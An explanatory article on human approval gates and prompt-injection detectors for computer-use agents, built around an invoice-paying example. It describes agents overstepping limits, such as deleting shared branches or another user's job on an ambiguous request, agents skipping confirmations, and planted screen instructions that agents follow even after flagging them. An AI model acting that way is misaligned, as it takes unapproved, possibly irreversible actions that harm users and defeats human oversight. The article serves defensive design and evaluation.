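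A company that later needs to know who approved a payment must keep its own record. Google recommends logging the prompts, screenshots, requested actions, safety responses and the actions the application carried out. This list omits the person's answer, which should also be logged, along with the exact question and the time.

### Approval callbacks in OpenAI's software kits

OpenAI publishes software development kits (SDKs), libraries that run the agent loop for the developer. The developer supplies a callback, a function that the library calls at a set point and whose return value determines what happens next. In OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample for agents that work from screenshots, the callback `before_action` receives each action and returns true or false.

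For agents that work inside web pages, the corresponding callback is `confirm`. OpenAI demonstrates it with a form that creates a visitor badge for Mira. The callback lets the model type "Mira" into the name field and click "Create badge", and refuses everything else. After the run, the program checks that the badge appears on the page before it reports success.

The developer wrote the approval in this sample in advance as a rule, so no person confirms anything, despite the callback's name. That works for a badge with a known name, but a payment whose amount comes from an invoice needs a callback that prompts a person for approval. OpenAI's booking demo does this before the agent submits a fictional reservation.

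The badge sample does have one advantage over coordinates, which is that the model requests each click by the control's name, so the callback can identify the button. The application chooses these names, such as "save", and gives the model the list. If the accounting program runs in a browser, the names make it much easier to tell "Release" from "Save draft".

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its Agents SDK, describes a fuller procedure for tools, meaning functions that the model can ask the application to run:

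1. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or when a function of the developer's says so.
2. When the model requests that tool, the run pauses and returns a list of interruptions, each with the tool's name and the values the model wants to pass to it.
3. The application shows these to a person and records an approval or a rejection for each.
4. The run resumes from where it stopped, and pauses again if another request needs approval.

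The guide lists this setting for several kinds of tools, including ordinary functions and shell commands, but not for the screenshot-based computer tool. A developer could still use it for the invoice agent by writing a function called `release_payments` that takes a list of draft numbers. The clerk would then approve specific drafts instead of a click. But the application would also have to block the "Release" button on the screen, or the agent could click it without calling the function.

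In one of the guide's examples, an email needs approval only if its subject contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject, so a refund email with the subject "your money back" would go out without approval. A rule for payments should depend on facts the model can't reword, such as the amount or whether the account is new.

An approval normally covers one request, which the SDK identifies by a unique number. The developer can also offer an "always approve" option that approves every later request for the same tool during the run. That approval still applies if the application saves and reloads the run. With `release_payments`, carelessly choosing "always approve" for the first payment would approve all the others.

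If the clerk has gone home, the application can save the paused run and its pending request in a database, and the clerk can answer in the morning. OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with the saved run, in case the developer changes the agent in the meantime. It also warns that continuing a conversation with the model doesn't restore a browser session or a login. By morning, the accounting program may have logged the agent out, and the half-finished payment form may be gone.

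### Batches and scripts

Suppose the agent sends three actions in one response: select all the payment drafts, click "Release", and click "OK" in the box that appears. An application that asks for the clerk's approval only between responses will ask after the money has been sent. Anthropic's rule of checking before each action and OpenAI's advice to stop a batch before the first action that needs confirmation both prevent this.

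Older applications are likely to get this wrong. In OpenAI's preview tool, each request contained one action, but the later tool returns a list of actions. Code written to inspect one action per request may inspect only the first in the list.

If an application stops partway through a batch of actions, it has to tell the model which ones ran. Anthropic requires a result for every action in the batch and rejects the next request if one is missing. When an action fails, the application marks it as an error and describes what happened, then gives each later action a fixed message saying that it didn't run because an earlier one failed. The application can report a refusal in the same format, as long as the description says the user declined. If the description says only "error", Claude may reasonably retry a payment that the user refused.

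Developers who don't want to manage this can set Claude to request at most one action per response. This makes a simple check easier to get right, but it slows the agent because every click requires another exchange with the model.

The typing action for Google's older Gemini 2.5 model presses Enter afterwards by default, which submits many forms. An application that treats all typing as harmless could therefore let the agent submit a payment without a click. Google's newer version presses Enter only when the model specifies it.

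Scripts make the problem harder, because one of the short programs OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra could release every draft on the screen in a loop. OpenAI's sample application prints the whole script and asks the user to type "yes" to run it. If the user types anything else, it tells the model that the user declined.

OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and expects real applications to enforce rules for particular actions. An accounts clerk probably can't read the script, and even a programmer couldn't tell from it what will be at a given screen position or how many drafts the loop will find. If a person approves the script when there are eight drafts and another is added before it runs, they may release all nine.

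OpenAI's solution is to put the check inside the functions that the script calls. The click function, for example, can pause, prompt the clerk to approve that particular click, and continue only if the clerk says yes. The script can then be any length, because each risky step still has to pass the check.

This works only if the script has no other way to click. In OpenAI's Python example, the script can use the mouse-control library directly, so a developer would have to remove that access. OpenAI also warns that restricting what a Python script can see is not a security boundary. It is safer to keep the mouse controls in a separate program and allow the script only to send requests to it.

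Pausing a script to wait for a person can also break the run. The sample application waits 30 seconds for the script's results, which is less time than many people take to answer. OpenAI points out that this limit ends the wait but doesn't stop the script. If the clerk approves the payment after five minutes, the application may already have reported a failure when the script releases the payment. The environment that runs the script has to enforce the time limit, and the limit has to allow for the pause.

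### When the screen changes during the pause

A clerk approves a payment of 1,800 dollars. While the approval request was open, however, a colleague added another draft to the same group, or a pop-up moved the "Release" button and put something else in its place. If the application then performs the click the agent originally proposed, it does something the clerk didn't approve. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

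OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample guards against this by checking the heading's position a second time. That check is enough for a locker number, but a payment amount can change while the button beside it stays in the same place.

The application should therefore record what the clerk approved, such as the suppliers, amounts and account numbers, and read those values again just before clicking. Comparing whole screenshots would be too strict, because even a change in the on-screen clock would cancel the approval. If a value has changed, the application should discard the approval and ask again.

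The drafts can still change in the short gap between the second reading and the click. Companies can close that gap only with support from the accounting program. For example, the program could accept an order to release specific drafts at specific amounts, and reject the order if any of them have changed.

Google's instruction to get a fresh screen after the user confirms is weaker because it is directed at the model. The model may then request a slightly different click, and the application has to decide whether the earlier approval still applies. It can do this without trusting the model by comparing the recorded values.

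### Questions that look like the end of the task

When a model asks for approval in text, the question can end the run because the software may treat it as a final answer. Anthropic's sample loop treats a response that requests no actions as a completed task. Google's sample prints "Agent finished:" and the model's text, and OpenAI's script-based sample prints the text and returns. If the model writes "Shall I release these eight payments?", all three programs stop there. The payments are not released, but the clerk may not learn that the agent was waiting for approval.

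*How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?* describes a more confusing version of this from May 2025, in which a developer's run got stuck. The phrase about confirming with the user appeared in a summary of the model's reasoning, but the model had requested a harmless screenshot and the list of safety checks was empty.

Acknowledgement fields are for warnings from the provider, while a question from the model needs an ordinary reply. OpenAI now tells developers to pass such a question to the user before continuing. It also advises them to inspect the last output for a request for help and check the result. For the invoice agent, the application can count the drafts in the accounting program. If there are fewer than expected, that output was probably not a final answer.

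Developers can also give the model a custom tool for consulting the user, such as `yield_to_user` in Google's example. The model calls it with a reason when an action is unsafe or ambiguous, and the application can recognize the call. The model may still write its question in plain text instead, so the application needs to handle both.

### An approval gate in pseudocode

The following sketch combines these precautions. It is a simplified design for the invoice agent and doesn't come from any provider.

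```
run_turn(response):
    if response requests no action:
        if the expected drafts exist:  return FINISHED
        answer = ask_person(response.text, wait = 30 minutes)
        return answer, or PAUSED if there is none

    if the provider blocked an action:  return report(NOTHING RAN)
    if the provider attached a warning:
        answer = ask_person(warning, all actions, wait = 30 minutes)
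        if answer is not YES:  return report(NOTHING RAN)

    for each action, in order:
        outcome = gate(action)
        add outcome to report
        if outcome is not DONE:
            mark every later action NOT RUN
            leave the loop
    return report, new screenshot, and any acknowledgement a person gave

gate(action):
    seen = inspect(action)      # page, button, suppliers, amounts, accounts
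    rule = policy(seen)         # ALLOW, ASK, HAND_OFF or BLOCK

    if rule is BLOCK:     return BLOCKED
    if rule is HAND_OFF:  return let_person_do_it(seen)
    if rule is ASK:
        answer = ask_person(seen, wait = 30 minutes)
        if answer is NO:        return REFUSED
        if there is no answer:  return TIMED_OUT
        if inspect(action) differs from seen:  return SCREEN_CHANGED
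    perform(action)
    return DONE
```

The click function that scripts use should also call `gate`, so that a loop over eight drafts is treated the same as a batch of eight clicks. If `gate` returns anything except DONE, the script has to end. Otherwise it might continue as though the payment had gone through.

Silence never counts as approval here. If a check breaks or nobody answers, the application holds the action back, which is called failing closed. After a timeout, the payment stays a draft. The application can save the question for the clerk and let the agent work on other invoices, as long as it tells the model that the payment didn't go out.

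A refusal should apply to the payment, not just to one click. If the clerk refuses and the model then tries the keyboard shortcut for "Release", `inspect` should identify the same payment and `policy` should block it. An application that stores only the refused coordinates would prompt the clerk again or let the shortcut through.

Most of the difficulty is in `inspect` and `policy`, which take one line each in the sketch. If `inspect` can't determine what a click will do, `policy` should return ASK. In an unfamiliar program, the user could then be asked to approve almost every step, so the gate suits programs whose buttons the developer knows.

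### Watch mode and what followed it

In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator had a watch mode that kept the user present on sensitive sites. This mode depended less on recognizing each risky click, because the software needed to recognize only the website. The user could then stop any action there, including ones that nobody had listed in advance.

Watch mode could check that the user was active but not that they were paying attention. Someone could keep the page open and move the mouse while talking on the phone. A careful user had to follow a slow agent through every step to catch one bad email, so the agent saved them little time.

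Current products mostly pause the agent to ask a person a question. Anthropic's Cowork asks before Claude enters an application, and in the default mode of Anthropic's browser extension, Claude checks its own actions and asks when it finds a problem. Microsoft's preview feature can email the question to a reviewer, so nobody has to be at the screen. OpenAI's booking demo for developers keeps part of the older idea by letting a person watch the browser, take control, give it back or stop the run, and the agent still asks before it submits the reservation.

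## How often agents ask when they should, and whether people catch the errors

A confirmation prevents harm only if the agent asks before the risky step and the person who answers notices what is wrong. Since January 2025, OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents ask. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of how often people notice errors, but the participants reviewed a coding agent rather than an agent that does tasks such as paying invoices.

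### Operator's first results

Operator made 13 errors when OpenAI ran it on 100 tasks without safeguards, and five of them were irreversible or possibly severe. Because the sample is small, the true rate of serious errors on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

OpenAI then tested the version with safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Its average recall was 92%.

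That is less reassuring for a long task. If a task has five risky steps and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of at least one missed question is

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34, or 34%.

The misses probably aren't independent. An agent that doesn't recognize a change to a supplier's stored bank account as risky will tend to overlook it every time. In the extreme case, where the agent asks at all five steps or at none, the chance of a miss falls to 8%, but a miss then means that all five steps go ahead without confirmation.

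A missed question does no harm if the action was correct, so recall alone doesn't show how much risk remains. OpenAI stated that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%, but didn't publish the calculation. A question can't prevent an error that the person then approves, so the figure holds only if the user is very attentive. With recall of 92%, a 90% reduction requires the person to stop about 98% of the wrong actions they are asked about (0.90 ÷ 0.92). If Operator asked more reliably before the most harmful actions than before others, the person could be slightly less vigilant, but would still have to catch nine errors in ten.

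### Newer scores and a change of method

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported a recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with tools for research and running code. Recall was 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for a later version of Operator built on OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI described the 91.0% as an underestimate, apparently because the test had marked some correct behavior as a failure.

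The card also reported how often ChatGPT agent asked when it should have for three critical kinds of action. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. The financial transactions it was supposed to confirm were probably mostly purchases, because OpenAI intended the agent to refuse transfers between accounts altogether. In a separate test, it refused high-stakes financial tasks 89% of the time. The figure for financial transactions is therefore probably weak evidence of how reliably the agent would ask before paying a supplier.

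OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks where it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. This is weak evidence, since an agent that fails 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 6% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports changes to both the training and the test. Previously, OpenAI had trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written policy included with the model's instructions. OpenAI sets one part of this policy, for high-risk actions, and developers can adjust another part. OpenAI can now correct its part quickly, but a developer who writes an unusual policy can't assume that the published scores still apply.

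OpenAI introduced a new version of the test at the same time and ran it on two older models for comparison. It used the same three categories in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that April and again for GPT-5.6 in July. The 2026 scores can reasonably be compared with one another, but not with those from 2025.

| Date | Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | Confirmations in general |
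|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, first test | Operator | Not given | Not given | 92% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 100.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| March 2026, new test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The 2026 cards don't define the score, though it presumably still measures how often the model asks when it should. They also don't give the number of test cases, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.98 on financial transactions could be chance. If the drop is real, a model that makes 50 payments a week for a company would make about one of them without asking. An approval gate in the application would still stop that payment.

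The general score has barely moved, ranging from 0.91 to 0.94 across all seven models in OpenAI's July 2026 table, including the smaller versions of GPT-5.6. At 0.93, an agent has a 30% chance of failing to ask at least once in a task with five independent risky steps. Some of these misses may be borderline cases where people would also disagree about whether to ask.

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary tasks than Operator did. One OpenAI test checks whether a model avoids overwriting a user's changes and data while it works. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. OpenAI deliberately includes obstacles in this test, so the scores don't measure how often the models make mistakes in everyday use. They do suggest that model improvements haven't yet made confirmations unnecessary.

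### Why an agent skips a question

An agent may recognize that an action is serious and still not ask, because it believes the user has already agreed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent searched for matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

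In another example, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a group of shared computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

The invoice agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the clerk writes "pay Hartley" and the accounting program lists both Hartley Tools and Hartley Transport. An agent that picks one and treats the clerk's message as approval has itself made the most important decision, which company to pay. OpenAI's requirement that pre-approval be explicit addresses this if the agent notices that both companies match.

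### Asking too often

OpenAI's confirmation tables report recall but not how often models ask unnecessary questions, so a high score could reflect either good judgment or a habit of asking about everything. A model that asked before every click would be useless, yet it would have perfect recall.

OpenAI measured "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in tests based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations and grouped it with deceptive behaviors, which seems harsh. Those conversations don't involve operating a computer, so the results can't show how often computer-use agents ask unnecessarily, a figure the confirmation tables also lack.

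How often an agent asks can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI says in its guide to GPT-6 Astra that the model is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and that it may therefore stop when the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on. A company that switches models may find that its staff get more questions even though its rules haven't changed.

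### How often people say yes

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%, but neither post explains how the rate was calculated, so the difference isn't good evidence that people have become less careful.

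A 97% approval rate also doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To judge reviewers, we need to know whether the few requests they refuse are the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's figures on settings are better evidence that users find the requests tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of those rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do nearly anything, because it can write a program to do it. Sixty-two percent of users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in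 the mode that skips requests.

Some of these users may have had good reasons, such as working on an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it. Still, too many questions can annoy people into bypassing the checks, which leaves them less protected than fewer questions would have. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted an automated reviewer because permission requests were tiring its engineers and pushing them toward bypassing the checks entirely.

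### The planted command

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring.

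Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why an automated reviewer would replace most of these requests. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete a year of their work. But people may be more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

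Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which would explain part of the decline over a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of all commands, as ordinary users do, some of the 143 refusals may have had nothing to do with the danger.

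These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they would have to cause very large errors to explain the gap between 13.6% and the 98% that OpenAI's estimate for Operator implies.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This rate is much higher than in ordinary use because the sessions already looked suspicious, but it shows that people let harmful actions through on real projects too.

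### Why people stop reading

Anthropic says people who see many permission requests "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", a problem it calls approval fatigue. Psychologists use the broader term habituation for a response that weakens as the same signal repeats. Permission requests can easily cause habituation because they look the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous, the right answer is nearly always yes, and clicking yes lets the person get back to work.

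Approving requests without reading them can be a sensible use of time in the short run. If reading a request carefully takes ten seconds and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, finding each dangerous request takes nearly three hours of reading. Few people would keep that up in the middle of another job, and Anthropic notes that developers can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

People may also not realize that they have stopped checking. The first of two studies in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on 12 participants' everyday use of AI, found that lapses in effective oversight often happened without the person being aware of them. Participants could describe such lapses but might not recognize them as they happened.

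In the second study, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent while researchers recorded their gaze, actions and physiological signals. The study compared sessions in which the agent's work was correct, visibly failed or contained a hidden flaw. Hidden flaws are more worrying with the invoice agent, because the clerk will notice if a payment form crashes but may miss a wrong account number in a form that looks complete.

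A company therefore can't find out whether its confirmations work by asking the clerk, who may sincerely report having checked every payment.

### What better asking can and can't fix

Combining the two rates with Operator's five serious errors in 100 tasks requires assuming that all five occurred at steps where the agent should have asked.

| Share of errors the person notices when asked | Serious errors left if the agent asks 92% of the time | Serious errors left if it always asks |
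|---|---|---|
| 98%, implied by OpenAI's estimate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 60%, the figure invented for the invoice example | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 13.6%, from Anthropic's test | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Teaching the agent to ask every time removes most of the remaining errors if people notice nearly all of them, but almost none if people notice only 13.6%. OpenAI's models already score 0.98 or higher on financial transactions, so a company that pays invoices could now gain more by helping people catch errors than by making the agent ask more often.

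The last row is only a warning, because reviewing code differs from reviewing payments. In Anthropic's test, people judged commands, which can be long and technical. The clerk would judge a supplier, an amount and an account number, and may remember that Hartley never bills more than 3,000 dollars. If the company follows a sensible list of actions that need approval, the clerk would also get far fewer requests than a programmer does.

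Other differences make the clerk's job harder. Someone reviewing a command can see exactly what the computer will run, but the clerk may have to rely on the agent's description of a click. The clerk's mistakes may also be harder to undo, because a company may never recover a payment, while programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code. The clerk's detection rate could therefore be well above or below 13.6%.

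### Which changes might help people notice

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. A plan comes before the work starts, covers something the user cares about and takes some thought to review.

But people may also have good reason to reject plans more often. A user can turn down a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while few people have a preference about a command that lists files. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same error into a plan for some people and into a single request for others. Without that test, the 39% shows that people will reject plans, but not that they catch more errors in them.

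The clerk could use a plan to set which suppliers the agent may pay and the maximum amount, but would still have to approve the completed payments.

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers have worked out at least four ways to oversee coding agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. To avoid reading all the code an agent writes, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

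A test is a useful shortcut because it gives evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own description, though passing it guarantees only what was tested. The clerk might similarly compare the total of the payments with the total of the invoices. That would catch 1,800 mistyped as 8,100, but not the right amount sent to the wrong account. To catch that, the application should compare each account number with the one used for the supplier's previous payments.

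People who sense that something is wrong still need to find the error before they can correct it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats locating and defining errors as a distinct part of overseeing a computer-use agent. For the clerk, the application could mark the one account number that has changed. If it showed a long history of the agent's clicks instead, the clerk would have to search for the mistake.

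More involvement can also add steps. The same work describes research by Shao and colleagues in which people and agents performed better together, but communication problems increased the number of steps when the users were simulated. A design that helps the clerk find errors could lose its advantage if it adds long exchanges to each payment.

A fair comparison for the clerk is a person doing the same work without an agent, since people make mistakes then too. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) made this comparison in an experiment on manipulative interfaces, such as pages built to push people into choices they don't want. Each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, so the traps people miss anyway can be separated from those they miss because an agent is doing the work. The participants watched Operator on video and could pause it to simulate its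 requests for confirmation. The video kept the agent's behavior the same for everyone, but a person deciding when to pause is already paying some attention, unlike a clerk interrupted by a request during other work.

### The case for fewer questions

Suppose the invoice agent asks the clerk about 56 minor steps, such as changing labels and moving emails, and then about four payments. If the clerk behaves like Anthropic's testers, they will catch about 5% of errors in the payments after answering more than 50 earlier requests. If the agent asks only about the payments, the clerk will catch about 17%.

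Under the invented figures from the earlier cost rule, each payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong payment costs 2,000 dollars. At a 5% detection rate, the four payment questions prevent an expected loss of 4 dollars, and the 56 minor questions add less than 25 cents because a mislabeled email costs so little. At a 17% detection rate, the four payment questions prevent an expected loss of 13.60 dollars. Asking only those four questions therefore prevents about three times as much loss as asking all 60.

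This example uses programmers' detection rates and assumes that the number of requests caused the decline during a session, which Anthropic's test doesn't establish. But the argument holds even if the decline is small. With these figures, the four questions do better than the 60 if the minor ones lower the clerk's detection rate for payments by more than about a third of a percentage point.

The main objection is that the developer has to choose the right four. Removing a question leaves that action with no human check, and an attacker who learns which actions don't trigger a question can target them. A developer could easily leave out changes to a supplier's stored bank account. The developer should shorten the list by removing actions that are easy to undo, and keep rare actions with serious consequences even if nobody has ever seen them go wrong.

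Even with a short list, a clerk who sees four correct payments every night for six months may start approving them out of habit, just as with 60 requests. The application could help by grouping ordinary payments to known accounts and showing a payment to a changed account on its own screen. There the clerk would have to type the last four digits of the account number on the invoice, so they couldn't approve it with the same click as the others. Typing the digits isn't a full check, because a forged invoice would supply matching ones.

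Despite its testers' poor results, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. The study measured only testers answering many requests a day, so its results may not apply to a person who reviews one important change with time to think.

A company can measure how often its own clerk catches errors by adapting Anthropic's method. The company would occasionally show the clerk a payment request that has a wrong account number and can't send any money, then record whether the clerk stops it. The clerk should know that such checks happen, but not when. A few checks won't be enough to choose between two designs. If the clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

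## How classifiers read screenshots for planted instructions

A prompt-injection classifier examines the thousandth screenshot the same way as the first, while a clerk who has approved dozens of payments may stop reading them. The classifier can also act earlier than a confirmation, because it looks for the planted instruction rather than the payment or email that might result. However, it can miss an instruction or stop the agent over a harmless screen.

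Suppose the supplier's email asking "the AI assistant" to fill in a survey is open when the application takes a screenshot. A detector typically scores the screenshot and triggers a response if the score exceeds a threshold.

### What the detector scans

A detector that works from screenshots can find only what the screenshots show. If a planted instruction is at the bottom of a long email, it appears only after the agent scrolls down, so the detector has to scan every new screenshot. Text hidden in a webpage's code doesn't reach an agent that works from screenshots alone. But some agents also read the page's text, and their detectors have to check that text too.

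Anthropic's classifiers scan whatever its tools return. This should include the close-up images Claude gets when it zooms in, which can reveal small print that is illegible in a full screenshot. In May 2026, Anthropic told developers who had defined their own screenshot and click tools that the classifiers didn't run on their requests.

Google's detector checks the screenshots that an application includes in its requests.

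### Three kinds of detector

The simplest design uses optical character recognition to extract the text from the screenshot, then gives that text to a text model. If the agent works in a browser, the application can often take the text directly from the page, which avoids recognition errors.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 detectors, some for text and some for images. One text detector asks a capable language model whether the text contains a malicious instruction. Another tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text under examination. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably overridden that instruction. This second detector caught none of the malicious text in the test.

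Extracting the text also discards the layout. A line such as "Click OK to continue" may be harmless in a help page and dangerous in a fake pop-up window. When Liu and colleagues tested webpages with pop-ups designed to lure an agent into clicking, all their text detectors combined caught only 1.4% of the malicious text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 75% of the same attacks when given screenshots.

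A vision model examines the picture itself. Developers can prompt a general model to look for injections, as in the GPT-4o test, or train a smaller model to do so. If the malicious training examples come mostly from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, the trained model may learn to recognize forums rather than injections.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, addressed this by training on pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. If *x⁺* is the page with the injection, *x⁻* is the same page without it, and *f* is the detector's score, training minimizes

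½ [BCE(*f*(*x⁺*), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x⁻*), 0)] + *λ* × softplus(*m* − *f*(*x⁺*) + *f*(*x⁻*)).

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty for mislabeling a page. The last term penalizes the detector unless it scores the malicious version of a page higher than the harmless version by a margin *m*. Softplus makes this penalty fade smoothly as the gap grows, and *λ* sets its weight. Learning the page's topic or style does little to reduce this penalty, because both are the same in the two versions.

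The remaining design reads the agent's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a screenshot. Developers can train a small classifier, usually called a probe, to recognize patterns in the activations that accompany planted instructions. A probe adds little computation because the agent has to compute the activations anyway. The activations may also reflect whether the agent is treating a line as an instruction, which a separate detector can't observe. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, so a company that pays to use Claude or Gemini can't build one. The provider may also have to retrain the probe for each new model.

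The closest thing to a probe in *WAInjectBench* is a classifier trained on the numerical output of a separate image model. It missed every malicious screenshot in four of the six categories. This is weak evidence about probes inside an agent, because the image model was small and Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on general images instead of webpages.

Of the three providers, Anthropic has disclosed the most about its detector's design. In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic wrote that it runs "probes" that look for text hidden in pages, instructions embedded in images and deceptive interface elements. They run in parallel with the main model and add almost no delay. The name and speed would fit either a detector that reads activations or a small separate model running at the same time, and the guide doesn't specify which Anthropic uses. OpenAI's system card for Operator describes what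 the monitor did but not what kind of model it was. Google's developer guide doesn't explain how its detector works or how accurate it is.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a detector scores the survey email 0.9, a genuine supplier's "Please reply to confirm receipt" 0.6, and an ordinary invoice 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags the first two, while a threshold of 0.8 flags only the survey email. But a politely worded attack may also score 0.6, and the higher threshold would miss it.

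Developers can set a classifier's threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. *SnapGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for screenshot-based web agents, fixes the false-positive rate at 5% and measures how many attacks the detector catches. OpenAI tuned Operator's monitor for high recall.

Changing the threshold can't fix a detector that gives harmless and malicious content similar scores. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 text detectors on the kind of data that tools return to agents, such as records and confirmation messages. At its default threshold, one of them, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in one benchmark. It gave the highest possible score to a message that only reported a password update. When Liu raised the threshold to reduce false alarms to 1%, PIGuard caught just 2.1% of the injections.

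On another benchmark, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections at the same false-positive rate, but its training data included more than a thousand full examples from that benchmark. A Horizon-Labs detector, trained on inputs resembling those an agent receives, flagged none of the harmless outputs that PIGuard handled poorly. It caught 82.2% of the injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

Liu found that false-positive rates carried over fairly well between two agent benchmarks, while detection rates carried over poorly. Although Liu tested text rather than screenshots, the finding suggests that a company shouldn't choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark alone, because a high detection rate on someone else's attacks may not be informative. The company in the invoice example should try the detector on screens from its own mailbox and accounting program, where a low false-positive rate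 would be informative.

### What happens after a flag

The providers respond to a suspected injection in different ways.

| Product and date | What it checks | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | The screen | Pauses the run and asks the user whether to continue |
| Google's computer-use tool, September 2026 | Screenshots, if the developer turns the check on | Blocks execution |
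| Anthropic's computer-use tool, 2025 | Prompts, including screenshots | Steers Claude to ask the user for confirmation |
| Anthropic's computer-use tool, 2026 | What its tools return, including screenshots | Steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user |
| Claude in Chrome, 2026 | Incoming content and proposed actions | Blocks the action or pauses for approval |

Operator's pause didn't depend on the agent detecting anything. When OpenAI offered the underlying model to developers in March 2025, it kept the check as one of the warnings described earlier, which an application can ignore.

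A block also doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, and it works even if the clerk is asleep. But a false alarm can end the night's work unless the application handles it, such as by skipping the suspicious email and moving on to the next invoice. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reported in June 2026 that Google's detector stops the agent automatically. Google had also said it trained the model to resist injections, but hadn't published research or attack tests to support that claim.

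Steering disrupts the work least. The agent can ignore the survey and continue with the invoice, so a false alarm may have almost no effect on the task. But the protection depends on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify webpages as safe or malicious and, separately, to carry out tasks on the malicious pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged the page when classifying it. A reminder at the right moment might therefore help, but being able to recognize an injection isn't enough to stop a model from following it. The researchers didn't test whether a reminder from a separate classifier would prevent this.

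### Anthropic's change of wording

In 2025, Anthropic told developers that a classifier flag would steer Claude to "ask for user confirmation before proceeding with the next action". Its 2026 guide says instead that a flag steers Claude to "check whether the instruction really came from you before acting on it".

The newer wording allows Claude to continue without asking. Claude could check where the survey request came from by rereading the clerk's message, see that it doesn't mention a survey, then ignore the email and enter the invoice. The newer wording also covers only acting on the suspicious instruction, while the older wording covered whatever action came next.

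The change doesn't prove that Claude has stopped asking. Both versions include a warning that the protection isn't ideal when no human is in the loop, which would make little sense if Claude never asked. The product may not behave differently either, since Anthropic may only have described the same behavior more accurately.

Neither version guarantees a pause, because in both the classifier steers the model rather than stopping it. The model might still mistake a planted request for the user's own, as Operator did in OpenAI's survey test. If Claude makes that mistake, the application may receive another click to carry out.

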